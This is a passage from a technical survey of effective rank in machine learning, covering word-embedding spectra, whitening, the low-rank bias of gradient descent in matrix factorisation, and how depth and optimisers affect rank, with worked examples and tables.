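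*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined a different table of word vectors, the unembedding matrix, which a language model uses to turn its final representation into a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The 108 small models trained for the study had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings and differed in the amount of training text, batch size, learning rate and other settings. The paper concluded that the effective rank of the matrix is "predictive but not deterministic" of performance.

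A higher effective rank does not always mean a better embedding, as the random matrix shows, and the spectra of real embeddings suggest that this matters in practice. Some papers still treat higher as better. For example, *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026), a paper on a method for training language representations, states that higher values indicate richer representations.

*How Does Attention Help?* (2026) plots the spectrum of GPT-2's token embeddings, a matrix of 50,257 rows and 768 columns. About 10 to 30 singular values stand out, and the rest form a smooth bulk that closely matches a formula from random matrix theory. The match doesn't prove that the bulk is noise, because the formula used a covariance matrix estimated from the same embeddings. But if the bulk is noise, it can make up most of the effective rank. For example, if 20 singular values of 5 are signal and the other 748 are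 noise with a value of 1, the effective rank is 701 at γ = 1 and 344 at γ = 2.

*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) gives another reason for a heavy tail. Word frequencies follow a power law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Under the paper's assumptions, the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix also follow a power law, and the smallest ones fall below the noise level. The paper studies how quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory, flattens the spectrum. A flatter spectrum has a higher effective rank, so rounding the numbers can raise the effective rank while making the embeddings less accurate.

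### Whitening

We can't determine from correlations whether a high effective rank improves embeddings or only accompanies other properties that do. Whitening comes closer to an experiment because it raises the effective rank to its maximum without changing the number of dimensions. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes the usual procedure.

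1. Subtract the average embedding from every embedding.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C and write it as C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and the diagonal of Λ contains their variances.
3. Multiply the centred embeddings by W = UΛ^(−1/2), which rotates them onto the principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.
4. Optionally, keep only the coordinates with the largest original variances.

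After whitening, every direction has variance 1, so all singular values are equal and the effective rank equals the number of dimensions kept. If every original variance is positive and we keep all the coordinates, whitening is invertible, so it loses no information. If a higher effective rank were enough to improve embeddings, whitening should help on every task.

Whitening does often help with similarity tests. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on measuring social bias in embeddings, whitened GPT-2's embeddings and compared them with human ratings on two lists of word pairs. The correlation rose from 0.263 to 0.620 on WordSim-353 and from 0.097 to 0.411 on SimLex-999. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) found smaller gains for sentences. For BERT, an early language model from Google, the average over seven similarity tests rose from 62.97 to 67.77, where 100 is perfect agreement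 in order. Two similar models gained about 7 points each. But on one of the seven tests, whitening lowered all three models' scores by 2 to 3 points.

Directions in which the embeddings have larger coordinates have more influence on cosine similarity. If all the embeddings have large coordinates along one common direction, any two of them have a high cosine similarity whatever they mean. Whitening removes this effect, so the other directions can show differences in meaning.

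Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested eight models on seven sentence classification datasets. Whitening lowered the average accuracy of every model and made 55 of the 56 results worse. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, for four of the models.

| Model | Dimensions | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
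| BERT | 768 | 79.47 | 76.28 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 1,536 | 84.45 | 77.29 |
| AnglE-LLaMA | 4,096 | 84.30 | 70.45 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.45 | 66.24 |

A classifier learns how much weight to give each direction, so it can reduce the influence of a dominant one without whitening. Whitening also makes weak, noisy directions as large as strong ones, which probably makes it harder to learn good weights from a few thousand examples.

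Whitening normally makes every pair of embeddings equally similar, with a cosine of −1/(N − 1), when there are N embeddings and at least N − 1 dimensions. A sentence's nearest neighbours are then meaningless, although the effective rank is N − 1, the highest possible value for N centred rows. One of the seven datasets has 3,777 sentences, fewer than LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions. Whitening lowered LLaMA's accuracy on this two-label dataset from 90.36% to 60.80%. If Forooghi and colleagues fitted the whitening to those same sentences, as their algorithm suggests, the shortage of sentences probably caused the drop. It would also help to explain why they found larger losses in models with more dimensions.

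Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved BERT and LLaMA on similarity tasks, but not models already fine-tuned to produce good sentence embeddings. It made the OpenAI embeddings worse. The LLaMA 2 embeddings went from almost completely uneven to almost perfectly isotropic without a matching improvement in accuracy.

The effective rank can also fail to reflect the change that makes whitening useful. *Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (2026) identifies internet-connected devices from descriptions of their network behaviour. Whitening lowered the average cosine similarity between 28 device embeddings from 0.948 to 0.073, but the effective rank rose only from 23.1 to 26.5, and it could not have risen much more with only 28 embeddings. The effective ranks must have been computed on centred embeddings, since 28 uncentred vectors of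 equal length with an average cosine of 0.948 can't have an effective rank above about 12 at γ = 1. Centring had therefore already removed the shared direction that caused the high cosines.

### Fewer dimensions for some tasks

How evenly the variance of embeddings should be spread across dimensions depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied models that produce different embeddings depending on an instruction, such as one that asks for embeddings suited to search. They measured isotropy with IsoScore, which is close to 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all dimensions and close to 0 when it is concentrated in a few. For gte-Qwen2, a model with 3,584 dimensions, the average score was 0.005 with instructions for classification and 0.078 with instructions for search queries. The classification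 embeddings worked well even though their variance was much less evenly spread.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano also shortened the embeddings by keeping only the first few coordinates. In classification, gte-Qwen2 lost little with 8 dimensions. It scored 76.34 with only 2, while E5-large, a smaller model, scored 75.69 with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Clustering needed about 128 dimensions, and search scores fell by about 1.5 points at 512. Methods that choose the directions more carefully, such as principal component analysis, gave similar trends. The number of dimensions an embedding needs therefore depends heavily on the task, so a single effective rank cannot predict it for every task.

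The directions with the largest singular values may also be the wrong ones to count. In *Do We Really Need All Those Dimensions?*, Inkiriwang, Bölücü and colleagues (2025) looked for label-free measures that predict how well compressed embeddings work. One measure, eigenspace overlap, is the degree to which the main directions of the compressed embeddings coincide with those of the originals. Across four types of task, its rank correlation with performance was 0.60 to 0.72 for GloVe, a static embedding from 2014, but 0.18 to 0.38 for BERT and 0.09 to 0.30 for E5, a more recent embedding model.

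Inkiriwang and colleagues found that a single direction dominated the cosine similarities of BERT and E5, although a classifier gave it little weight. When they removed the strongest direction before measuring the overlap, the correlations rose to between 0.44 and 0.60 for BERT and between 0.35 and 0.54 for E5, but they fell for GloVe. The study covers only three models, all tested on English. Still, it suggests that anyone who finds a low effective rank in modern text embeddings could check it by removing the strongest direction and computing the rank again. If the value rises sharply, the low figure came from one direction that may have little to do with meaning.

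## Measuring low-rank bias in matrix factorisation

Studies of word embeddings use the effective rank to judge a finished matrix, while deep learning theorists use it to study what kind of solution a training procedure tends to reach. The theorists usually train a network simple enough to analyse on a problem with many exact solutions, some of much lower effective rank than others. In this setting, gradient descent tends towards low effective rank, for reasons that are now fairly well understood, but it does not always reach the lowest-rank solution.

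### Matrix completion and the nuclear-norm conjecture

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a partly observed matrix, such as a table of film ratings in which most users have rated only a few films. The observed entries are the training data, and the error on the other entries shows how well a solution generalises. Any values for the missing entries are consistent with the observed ones, so the task needs an assumption, usually that the true matrix has low rank. A 100×100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 5, 975 numbers are enough to specify it.

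Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observed entries is computationally intractable in general. A common substitute is to find the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is much easier. Given enough observed entries and some technical conditions, this method recovers the true matrix exactly.

Matrix factorisation writes the unknown matrix W as a product W2W1 and runs gradient descent on the two factors. This is equivalent to training a two-layer neural network without nonlinearities. Deep matrix factorisation uses N factors, where N is the depth. Narrow factors would force W to have low rank, but Gunasekar and colleagues reported in 2017 that gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions even with full-sized factors, if it starts close to zero and takes small steps. They conjectured that, as the starting values and step size approach zero, it finds the matrix with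 the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data.

They proved this for a special case of matrix sensing, a generalisation of matrix completion where each observation is a weighted sum of the unknown entries. The weights of each observation form a measurement matrix, and the proof requires that these matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the proof to factorisations of every depth. Like most theory in this area, their proof assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

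One of their examples also shows that gradient flow doesn't always minimise the effective rank. Suppose the data require only that the first two diagonal entries of a 3×3 matrix are equal and that each exceeds the third by 1. Starting from a small multiple of the identity matrix, gradient flow leads to diag(1, 1, 0), which has nuclear norm 2 and effective rank 2. A matrix with 1 in the four upper-left positions and 0 elsewhere fits equally well and has the same nuclear norm, but its rank is 1. Gradient flow can't reach it from this starting point because the off-diagonal entries start at zero and the data involve only diagonal entries.

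### The experiment on 100×100 matrices

Arora and colleagues tested the conjecture by completing random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. Each true matrix was the product of two thin matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Its nonzero singular values are nearly equal, so by a rough calculation its effective rank is about 4.9 for rank 5 and 9.7 for rank 10. The team ran gradient descent on all the observed entries at once, without any penalty, at depths 2, 3 and 4, and stopped when the training loss fell below one millionth or after a million steps. The learning rate and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 0.001. For comparison, they computed the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

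With many observed entries, all the methods recovered the true matrix, so this case gives no evidence for one explanation over another. With few observed entries, gradient descent reached solutions with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and the difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2. Depth 4 gave almost the same results as depth 3. The factorisations also recovered the true matrix with smaller errors than nuclear-norm minimisation did. The same pattern appeared in matrix sensing with random Gaussian measurements.

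The effective rank ignores scale, so a matrix can have a higher nuclear norm than another but a lower effective rank. Singular values of 3 and 3 give a nuclear norm of 6 and an effective rank of 2, while 6 and 1 give a nuclear norm of 7 and an effective rank of 1.51. For the same reason, a matrix with a lower effective rank is not necessarily closer to a low-rank matrix, so it matters that the errors fell too. Each point averages three runs from different starting weights. The true matrices were artificial and had nearly flat spectra, which real data seldom have.

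At depth 2, halving or quartering the standard deviation of the starting weights strengthened the tendency towards low effective rank, but doing so had no visible effect at depths 3 and 4. Arora and colleagues suspected that depth 2 might match the deeper factorisations, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

### Why large singular values grow faster

The bias towards low rank comes from how a product responds to changes in its factors. In the simplest case, each of the N factors is the same positive number w, so the product is σ = w^N. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases.

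1. A small increase in one factor raises σ by w^(N − 1) times as much. Gradient flow therefore changes each factor at the rate g · w^(N − 1).
2. Each factor's change contributes w^(N − 1) times its own rate to the change in σ. Together the N factors change σ at the rate N · g · w^(2N − 2).
3. Since w = σ^(1/N), this rate is N · g · σ^(2 − 2/N).

Arora and colleagues proved that the same formula holds for every singular value σ_r of a matrix product, where g_r is the pull along that value's pair of singular directions. It holds even if those directions rotate during training, because at each instant a vector of fixed length can only change at right angles to itself, and such a change adds nothing to σ_r.

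The proof assumes gradient flow and a balanced start, in which W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) = W_jW_jᵀ for each pair of neighbouring factors. This condition gives all the factors the same nonzero singular values and aligns the singular vectors of neighbouring factors, so each σ_r is the Nth power of a singular value shared by all N factors. Setting every factor to the same multiple of the identity satisfies the condition exactly, and small random weights satisfy it approximately because both sides are close to zero.

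The third column below gives the factor by which the rates of change of two singular values, 0.1 and 0.01, differ under the same pull. The last two columns use a different example, in which two directions both start at 0.001 and one has twice the pull of the other. They show the weaker direction's singular value when the stronger one's reaches 1, and the effective rank of the pair at that moment.

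| Depth N | Power 2 − 2/N | Rate at 0.1 divided by rate at 0.01 | Weaker value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.032 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 21.5 | 0.0060 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 0.0038 | 1.02 |

At depth 1 there is no factorisation, and the weaker direction moves at half the speed of the stronger one. At depth 2 growth is exponential, so the stronger direction, with twice the pull, keeps extending its lead. At depth 3 or more the weaker value stays below a limit, however large the stronger one becomes. In this example the limit is 0.008 at depth 3. Most of the fall in effective rank comes between depths 1 and 2, and depth 4 lowers it only slightly more than depth 3, much as in the experiment.

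Depth 2 was sensitive to the starting value because the weaker direction is at the square root of that value when the stronger one reaches 1. For the weaker direction to be as low as 0.0060 at that point, the directions would have to start at about 0.000036 instead of 0.001.

In practice, the pull differs between directions and weakens as the product comes to fit the data in each one, so the formula alone doesn't determine the final effective rank. If fitting the data requires ten equally strong directions, those that lag early on eventually catch up. The bias toward low rank lasts only if the early directions can fit the data on their own, as they can with a sparsely observed low-rank matrix. Arora and colleagues saw singular values start slowly and then rise suddenly, as predicted, both in artificial matrices and when training on 10,000 entries from a 943×1682 table of film ratings.

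### A 2×2 problem in which every norm grows

The experiment cast doubt on the nuclear norm, but some other norm might still have described the solutions. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled this out with a matrix that has only one missing entry, x:

```
x  1
1  0
```

The determinant is x · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1 for every x, so every exact solution has rank 2. The singular values have product 1 and differ by |x|, so their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(x² + 4).

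| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.618, 0.618 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10, 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, but the effective rank keeps falling as x moves away from zero in either direction. Razin and Cohen use Roy and Vetterli's definition of effective rank unchanged. The ordinary rank would not help here, because it is 2 for every solution and for every matrix with a nonzero determinant on the way to one.

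Gradient flow sends x to infinity if the initial product has a positive determinant. By the singular-value formula, a singular value's rate of change vanishes as the value approaches zero, so at depth 2 or more a positive singular value never reaches zero in finite time, and the determinant keeps its sign. If the current product has x and a in its top row and b and c in its bottom row, then xc − ab stays positive. As the loss falls, a and b approach 1 and c approaches 0, so x must grow to keep xc larger than ab. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the three known entries. When it is 0.00005, no error exceeds 0.01, so x must be larger than 0.99 × 0.99 / 0.01, which is about 98.

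Their theorem covers every depth from 2 upwards and assumes gradient flow, a balanced start and a positive initial determinant. At any moment with loss ℓ, it guarantees that:

- every norm of the product is at least a constant divided by √ℓ, minus another constant;
- the effective rank is at most 1 + 10√ℓ, rounding the constant slightly;
- the distance to the nearest rank-1 matrix is at most 4.25√ℓ, also rounded.

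With a loss of 0.0001, the effective rank is therefore at most 1.1. The distance bound also implies that the second singular value shrinks in this problem. A low effective rank alone doesn't establish this, because the effective rank also falls when the first singular value grows and the second stays the same.

Common random initialisations give a positive determinant with probability one half. If the entries of a factor are independent and symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of one row leaves their distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the determinant. The theorem gives no guarantee for the other half of the initialisations, where the determinant has the same sign as in the exact solutions. It also doesn't show that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved that separately for depth 2 when the initialisation is a multiple of the identity, and confirmed it in experiments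 for other cases.

The effect doesn't require the known diagonal entry to be exactly 0. If it is 0.01, a product with a positive initial determinant can fit the data only if x is at least 100. At x = 100 the matrix has rank 1 and nuclear norm 100.01, while the smallest possible nuclear norm is about 2. In runs with ordinary gradient descent, x grew as the loss fell until each run left the predicted curve, which happened later with smaller steps and smaller starting weights. The largest change came between depths 2 and 3.

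Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, find that the low-rank tendency persists even when the factors grow without limit. They propose a product UDVᵀ in which U and V have bounded norms and only the diagonal matrix D can grow. In their experiments, this product gave solutions that were truly low rank rather than approximately so. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, extends the argument against norm-based explanations to certain nonlinear networks, using ranks of multi-dimensional arrays.

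### Learning one direction at a time

The conjecture of 2017 assumes that training converges to a finite matrix, so the 2×2 problem doesn't strictly refute it. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample in which training does converge, a symmetric 4×4 completion problem. The known entries are 1, 100 and 100 above the diagonal and their mirror images below it. The fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm has eigenvalues 202 and 198, so its nuclear norm is 400 and its effective rank is almost exactly 2. From a vanishingly small start, gradient flow at depth 2 converges to a rank-1 matrix with nuclear norm 20,002, about 50 times as large.

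Their explanation is that gradient flow from a tiny start behaves like a greedy algorithm, which they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning.

1. Start from zero and find the direction along which the loss falls fastest.
2. Add a tiny amount of that direction to the matrix, then run gradient descent with the rank limited to 1 until it stops improving.
3. If the data still don't fit, add the best new direction, raise the limit to 2 and continue in the same way, one rank at a time.

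Near zero the loss is approximately linear in W, so each direction grows exponentially at its own rate, and the fastest is much larger than the others by the time any of them is large enough to matter. The equivalence needs technical assumptions, such as a unique best direction at every stage. Li and colleagues ran depth-2 gradient descent on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed. Over 20 random starts, its path came closer to the greedy one as the starting weights shrank. They also proved that for deeper products, at least early in training, the match depends much less on how small the starting weights are. This part of the theory uses the exact rank because it describes the limit in which the unlearned directions are zero.

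*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) conjectures a similar picture for networks of any depth.

 

According to the paper, gradient flow should move through networks of width 1 first, then width 2, and so on until one fits the data. Before each increase in width, training pauses near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

The pauses are easiest to see when every entry of the target is known. At depth 2, a direction whose target value is μ stays near zero until a time of roughly log(1/α)/(2μ), where α is its starting value, and then rises quickly to μ. Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) tracked the effective rank here in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, using a 200×200 target whose only nonzero eigenvalues were 10, 5 and 1. Both factors started at 0.01 times the identity and the step size was 0.01,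 so the three directions should appear after roughly 60, 110 and 460 steps. The effective rank starts at 200, because all the starting singular values are equal, then falls to 1 and climbs through a series of plateaus.

Their effective rank is the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, not the exponential of the entropy. The two definitions give plateaus at different heights.

| Eigenvalues learned so far | Rank | Nuclear norm over largest singular value | Exponential of the entropy |
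|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.89 |
| 10, 5, 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.29 |

Learning the third direction raises the ratio by only 0.1, which would be easy to miss in a noisy plot, but raises the entropy version by 0.4. The plateaus also appear only when there are gaps between the eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9.9, the two directions would appear within one step of each other, with no plateau between them.

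Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, keep the ratio definition and work out how large the gaps must be at depth 2. They then prove that if the target is perturbed by a small enough amount, there is still a period of training in which the effective rank stays close to that of the best low-rank approximation of the original target. They also bound how much the perturbation shifts the beginning and end of that period. This is useful for stopping training early to get a low-rank solution from noisy data.

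*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that between two rises of the staircase the network's prediction is a truncated singular value decomposition, which contains the strongest directions of the target at full strength and none of the others. The pause near each saddle lasts a time proportional to log(1/ρ), where ρ is the starting size, while the rise takes about the same time however small ρ is. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) solves the equations exactly for a symmetric factorisation, but its proof requires a starting matrix of full rank, which rules out narrow factors.

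All these results depend on small initial weights. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), wide networks with larger initial weights often learn in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights begin close to a solution and training behaves almost linearly. The staircase then disappears. A suitable choice of initial weights can prevent lazy training even in infinitely wide networks.

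### Random batches and weight penalties

In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of data at each step. Whether this randomness lowers the rank further seems to depend on which other terms the loss includes.

Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, studied matrix completion with L factors, where L is at least three, and a penalty on the squared weights. This penalty is equivalent to penalising the sum of the product matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L, so the loss already favours low rank. The penalty also creates many local minima of different ranks, and ordinary gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is too high. They proved that stochastic gradient descent always has some chance of jumping to a region of lower rank and, with suitable settings, no chance of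 jumping back.

They measure rank by passing each squared singular value of a weight matrix through a function that rises from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 above a threshold, then adding up the results. With a threshold of 0.1 and one of the functions they suggest, squared singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 give 1 + 1 + 0.19 = 2.19. Unlike the effective rank, this sum doesn't fall when the largest singular value grows, which suits a proof that small singular values vanish. However, it depends on the scale of the weights and on the threshold.

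In a test on a 2×2 completion problem, the ratio of the second singular value to the first fell to nearly zero after about 2,000 steps. With two singular values, this ratio determines the effective rank, which must therefore have dropped to about 1. Runs that branched off after this jump to lower rank, with a much smaller penalty, recovered the missing entry, and runs that branched off before it did not. In another comparison, all five depth-4 networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five depth-3 networks did.

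A drawback of the theorem is that the jumps don't stop at the correct rank. Given unlimited time, the rank falls to 1 or less, even if the true matrix has a higher rank. Wang and Jacot also warn that the predicted waiting time can be extremely long. Their proof assumes that each step draws an entry independently, but people commonly shuffle the data and go through all of it before repeating any, which may make a long run of draws from the same few columns impossible.

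Without the weight penalty, the randomness appears to matter much less. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model it as random motion whose strength depends on the current weights. They assume that the factors are balanced and aligned with the target, so each direction follows its own equation. The networks still learned the directions in decreasing order of size, but more slowly, and the noise along a direction peaked before the network had fully learned it. The paper tracks the strength of each direction separately and does not compute an effective rank.

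The two findings are compatible. With noise-free data and no penalty, every batch has zero gradient once the network fits the data, so nothing can cause a jump. The penalty prevents a perfect fit, so the gradients keep differing between batches for as long as training continues.

### Classification, and training without gradient descent

Most of this theory uses squared error, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained deep linear networks on ten classes with cross-entropy and no penalty, using five random starts per depth. The effective rank of the matrix of class scores after training fell as depth increased. An appendix gives their formula for effective rank.

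Their explanation is that, for weights of the same size, lower-rank matrices have a larger product. Suppose L + 1 matrices, each with a sum of squared entries equal to 1, have r equal singular values and aligned directions. Each singular value is 1/√r, and the size of the product (the square root of its sum of squared entries) is r^(−L/2). For ten classes, the most symmetric arrangement has rank 9. With four matrices, so that L = 3, its product has size 0.037, against 0.35 for a rank-2 arrangement. At L = 10, the rank-2 product is about 1,800 times larger than the rank-9 product. A larger product gives larger scores, which mean more confidence and a lower loss.

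Garrod and colleagues suggest that the rank-2 solutions may generalise worse because they place the ten classes around a circle, where neighbouring classes are closer in angle than in the symmetric arrangement. They also found that wider networks with random starting weights tended towards higher rank, which may be why the low-rank solutions are rare in ordinary training.

Depth might also favour low rank without gradient descent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) replaced gradient descent with guessing, drawing random weights until some fit the observed data. They proved that, for linear networks with normalised Gaussian weights, the guessed solutions generalise better as depth increases, and perfectly in the limit of infinite depth. A likely reason is that a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1 even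 before any data are fitted, because each multiplication widens the gaps between its singular values.

Width had the opposite effect. As the factors became wider, the guessed solutions eventually generalised no better than weights drawn without using the data, while gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth tested. A low effective rank after training is therefore better evidence of a bias in gradient descent when the factors are wide. In a narrow deep factorisation, it may partly reflect the product structure itself, and computing the effective rank of random products of the same shape would show how much.

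## Depth, optimisers and effective rank in neural networks

Most of the theory on matrix factorisation is about linear networks trained by gradient descent. Practical networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, and people often train them with other optimisers (the algorithms that determine how the weights change at each step). *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2023) tested whether depth still lowers the effective rank in such networks. The paper found that it does, even before training, and argued that the cause lies in the architecture and not only in gradient descent. Experiments with an optimiser that ignores the architecture suggest otherwise, at least for linear networks.

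### Random networks of different depths

Huh and colleagues started with untrained networks, 32 units wide and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers deep. For each depth they drew 4,096 sets of random weights, ran 256 random inputs through every network and computed the effective rank of the representations. They tried linear networks and networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and drew the weights from either a normal or a uniform distribution. In all four combinations the effective rank fell as depth increased, and its distributions at different depths overlapped only slightly.

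They dropped the exponential "for convenience", so what they call the effective rank is the entropy itself. A value of 1.4 corresponds to 4.1 directions, and 2.2 to 9.0. At width 32 the highest possible value is log 32, or 3.47. They also computed the entropy from a Gram matrix, so their results correspond to γ = 2. The entries of this matrix are cosines, which is equivalent to scaling every representation to length one without centring.

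For linear networks, Huh and colleagues proved that each added layer lowers the effective rank of the product of the weight matrices, in the limit of infinite width and with Gaussian weights. Their proof is for γ = 1. At γ = 2 there is a simple formula for the entropy of a product of L square matrices of width D:

entropy ≈ log D − (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(L + 1))

To derive it, let λ stand for the squared singular values, scaled to average 1. Random matrix theory gives the average of λⁿ as a Fuss–Catalan number. Differentiating that expression with respect to n at n = 1 gives the average of λ log λ, which is the sum in brackets. For a single layer, the shortfall is 1/2, the same as in Page's formula for a square matrix.

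| Layers | Entropy at width 32 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 1.64 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1.03 | 2.8 |

The last row is rough, because the formula assumes the width is much larger than the depth. The values that Huh and colleagues plotted for random networks run from about 1.0 to 2.2. They are similar to the formula's values for 4 to 16 layers but lower for one or two layers.

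ReLU networks can also have a low effective rank because random layers make different inputs look alike. If the representations of two inputs are at an angle θ, their cosine after a very wide random ReLU layer without bias terms is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. Two inputs at right angles therefore have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.83 after eight and 0.93 after sixteen. All the representations then share one dominant direction, which lowers the effective rank even if the remaining differences between inputs are spread over many directions. Subtracting the average representation would remove that direction. Huh and colleagues got the same trend with plain inner products and with correlations, but neither measure includes this subtraction.

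### Trained networks

Huh and colleagues trained nonlinear networks by gradient descent until they fitted the training data perfectly. The effective rank moved towards that of the target function, but deeper networks still ended with a lower effective rank. The networks with 4 or 8 layers did best on held-out data.

They repeated the comparison with six nonlinear activation functions, including tanh, ReLU, GELU and a sine function, at depths from 2 to 16. Effective rank fell with depth for all six. The plotted entropies lie between about 1.4 and 2.2, which corresponds to roughly 4 directions in the deepest networks and up to 9 in the shallowest.

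The optimiser comparison used linear networks with 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers on a least-squares problem, in which the network learns a matrix from pairs of inputs and outputs. It covered stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum, Adam, L-BFGS (which estimates the curvature of the loss), CMA-ES (an evolutionary search that uses no gradients) and random search, which drew 100,000 sets of weights and kept the best. The final effective rank depended on the optimiser, but for each one it was lower in deeper networks. All except random search reached zero training loss.

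Huh and colleagues tested whether deep networks end with a low effective rank only because they start with one. They gave shallower linear networks starting weights whose product had the same distribution as that of a 32-layer network, then trained all the networks for 4,000 passes through the data on a target of rank 24. The shallower networks still ended with higher effective ranks than the deeper ones.

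Effective rank stops falling with depth in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a linear network, this replaces each weight matrix W with W + I, where I is the identity matrix. The singular values of I are all equal. In tests on a low-rank problem, the effective rank of networks with residual connections levelled off after about 8 layers, while that of ordinary networks kept falling. Transformers have residual connections, so a language model with 80 layers does not necessarily have a lower effective rank than one with 40.

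### The dispute over the cause

Huh and colleagues conjecture that deeper networks tend towards low-rank solutions because a larger share of their weight settings give low-rank representations, which makes any ordinary search more likely to end at one. The work on matrix factorisation instead attributes the tendency to gradient descent, during which the larger singular values of a matrix product grow faster. Huh and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

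Their optimiser test supports the conjecture less strongly than it seems to. Every method in it except random search changes the weights of the separate layers step by step, so the product structure can also shape the path those methods take. Random search doesn't follow a path, but it didn't fit the data.

In *Depth Without the Magic*, Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021) used natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's predictions rather than its weights. With infinitely small steps, and under a technical condition, the product matrix then follows the same training path regardless of how many factors it has.

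The difference is easy to see in matrix completion. Suppose the only observed entry is the one in the middle of the matrix W1W2.

1. Ordinary gradient descent changes the middle row of W1 and the middle column of W2.
2. These changes move the whole middle row and middle column of the product, including entries that nobody has observed.
3. Natural gradient descent moves only the observed entry, as if there were no factorisation.

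For example, take a 2×2 matrix of ones with the lower-right entry missing. Gradient descent on a product of two matrices, initialised near zero, should fill in a value close to 1, giving an effective rank close to 1. Natural gradient descent leaves the entry near its starting value of 0, giving an effective rank of about 1.80.

Kerekes and colleagues compared ordinary and natural gradient descent on the rank-5 completion problem that Arora and colleagues had used. With two or more factors, ordinary gradient descent recovered the missing entries from few observations. Natural gradient descent fitted the observed entries but failed to recover the rest at every setting in an extensive search. The deep products were equally biased towards low-rank matrices under both methods, so this bias alone was not enough to produce a low-rank solution.

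They also separated the effect of the starting point from that of training. They built each factor from several random matrices, so the network started like one with six layers but trained like one with two. The starting point had a negligible effect on how well the network recovered the missing entries.

These experiments used only linear models, and the practical approximations of natural gradient descent may behave differently from the exact version. One experiment was a classification problem with 1,000 input features, of which only 20 mattered. When there were fewer examples than features, the exact method did no better than chance, while ordinary gradient descent reached up to 90% accuracy with a suitable architecture. Estimating the natural gradient from a much larger sample improved the method's accuracy, but it remained below that of ordinary gradient descent.

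The conjecture may hold for narrow networks. In the guessing experiments of Alexander and colleagues, depth helped without gradient descent, but not when the factors were very wide. The networks in the least-squares tests of Huh and colleagues were narrow for their depth, at 32 units wide and up to 32 layers deep.

### Weight decay and the size of the starting weights

People usually train large networks with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step and has much the same effect as a penalty on the sum of their squares. Wang and Jacot included such a penalty in their matrix completion problems. It favours low rank in a linear network with at least two layers.

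1. Suppose a direction passes through N layers with strengths w1, …, wN, whose product is the singular value σ.
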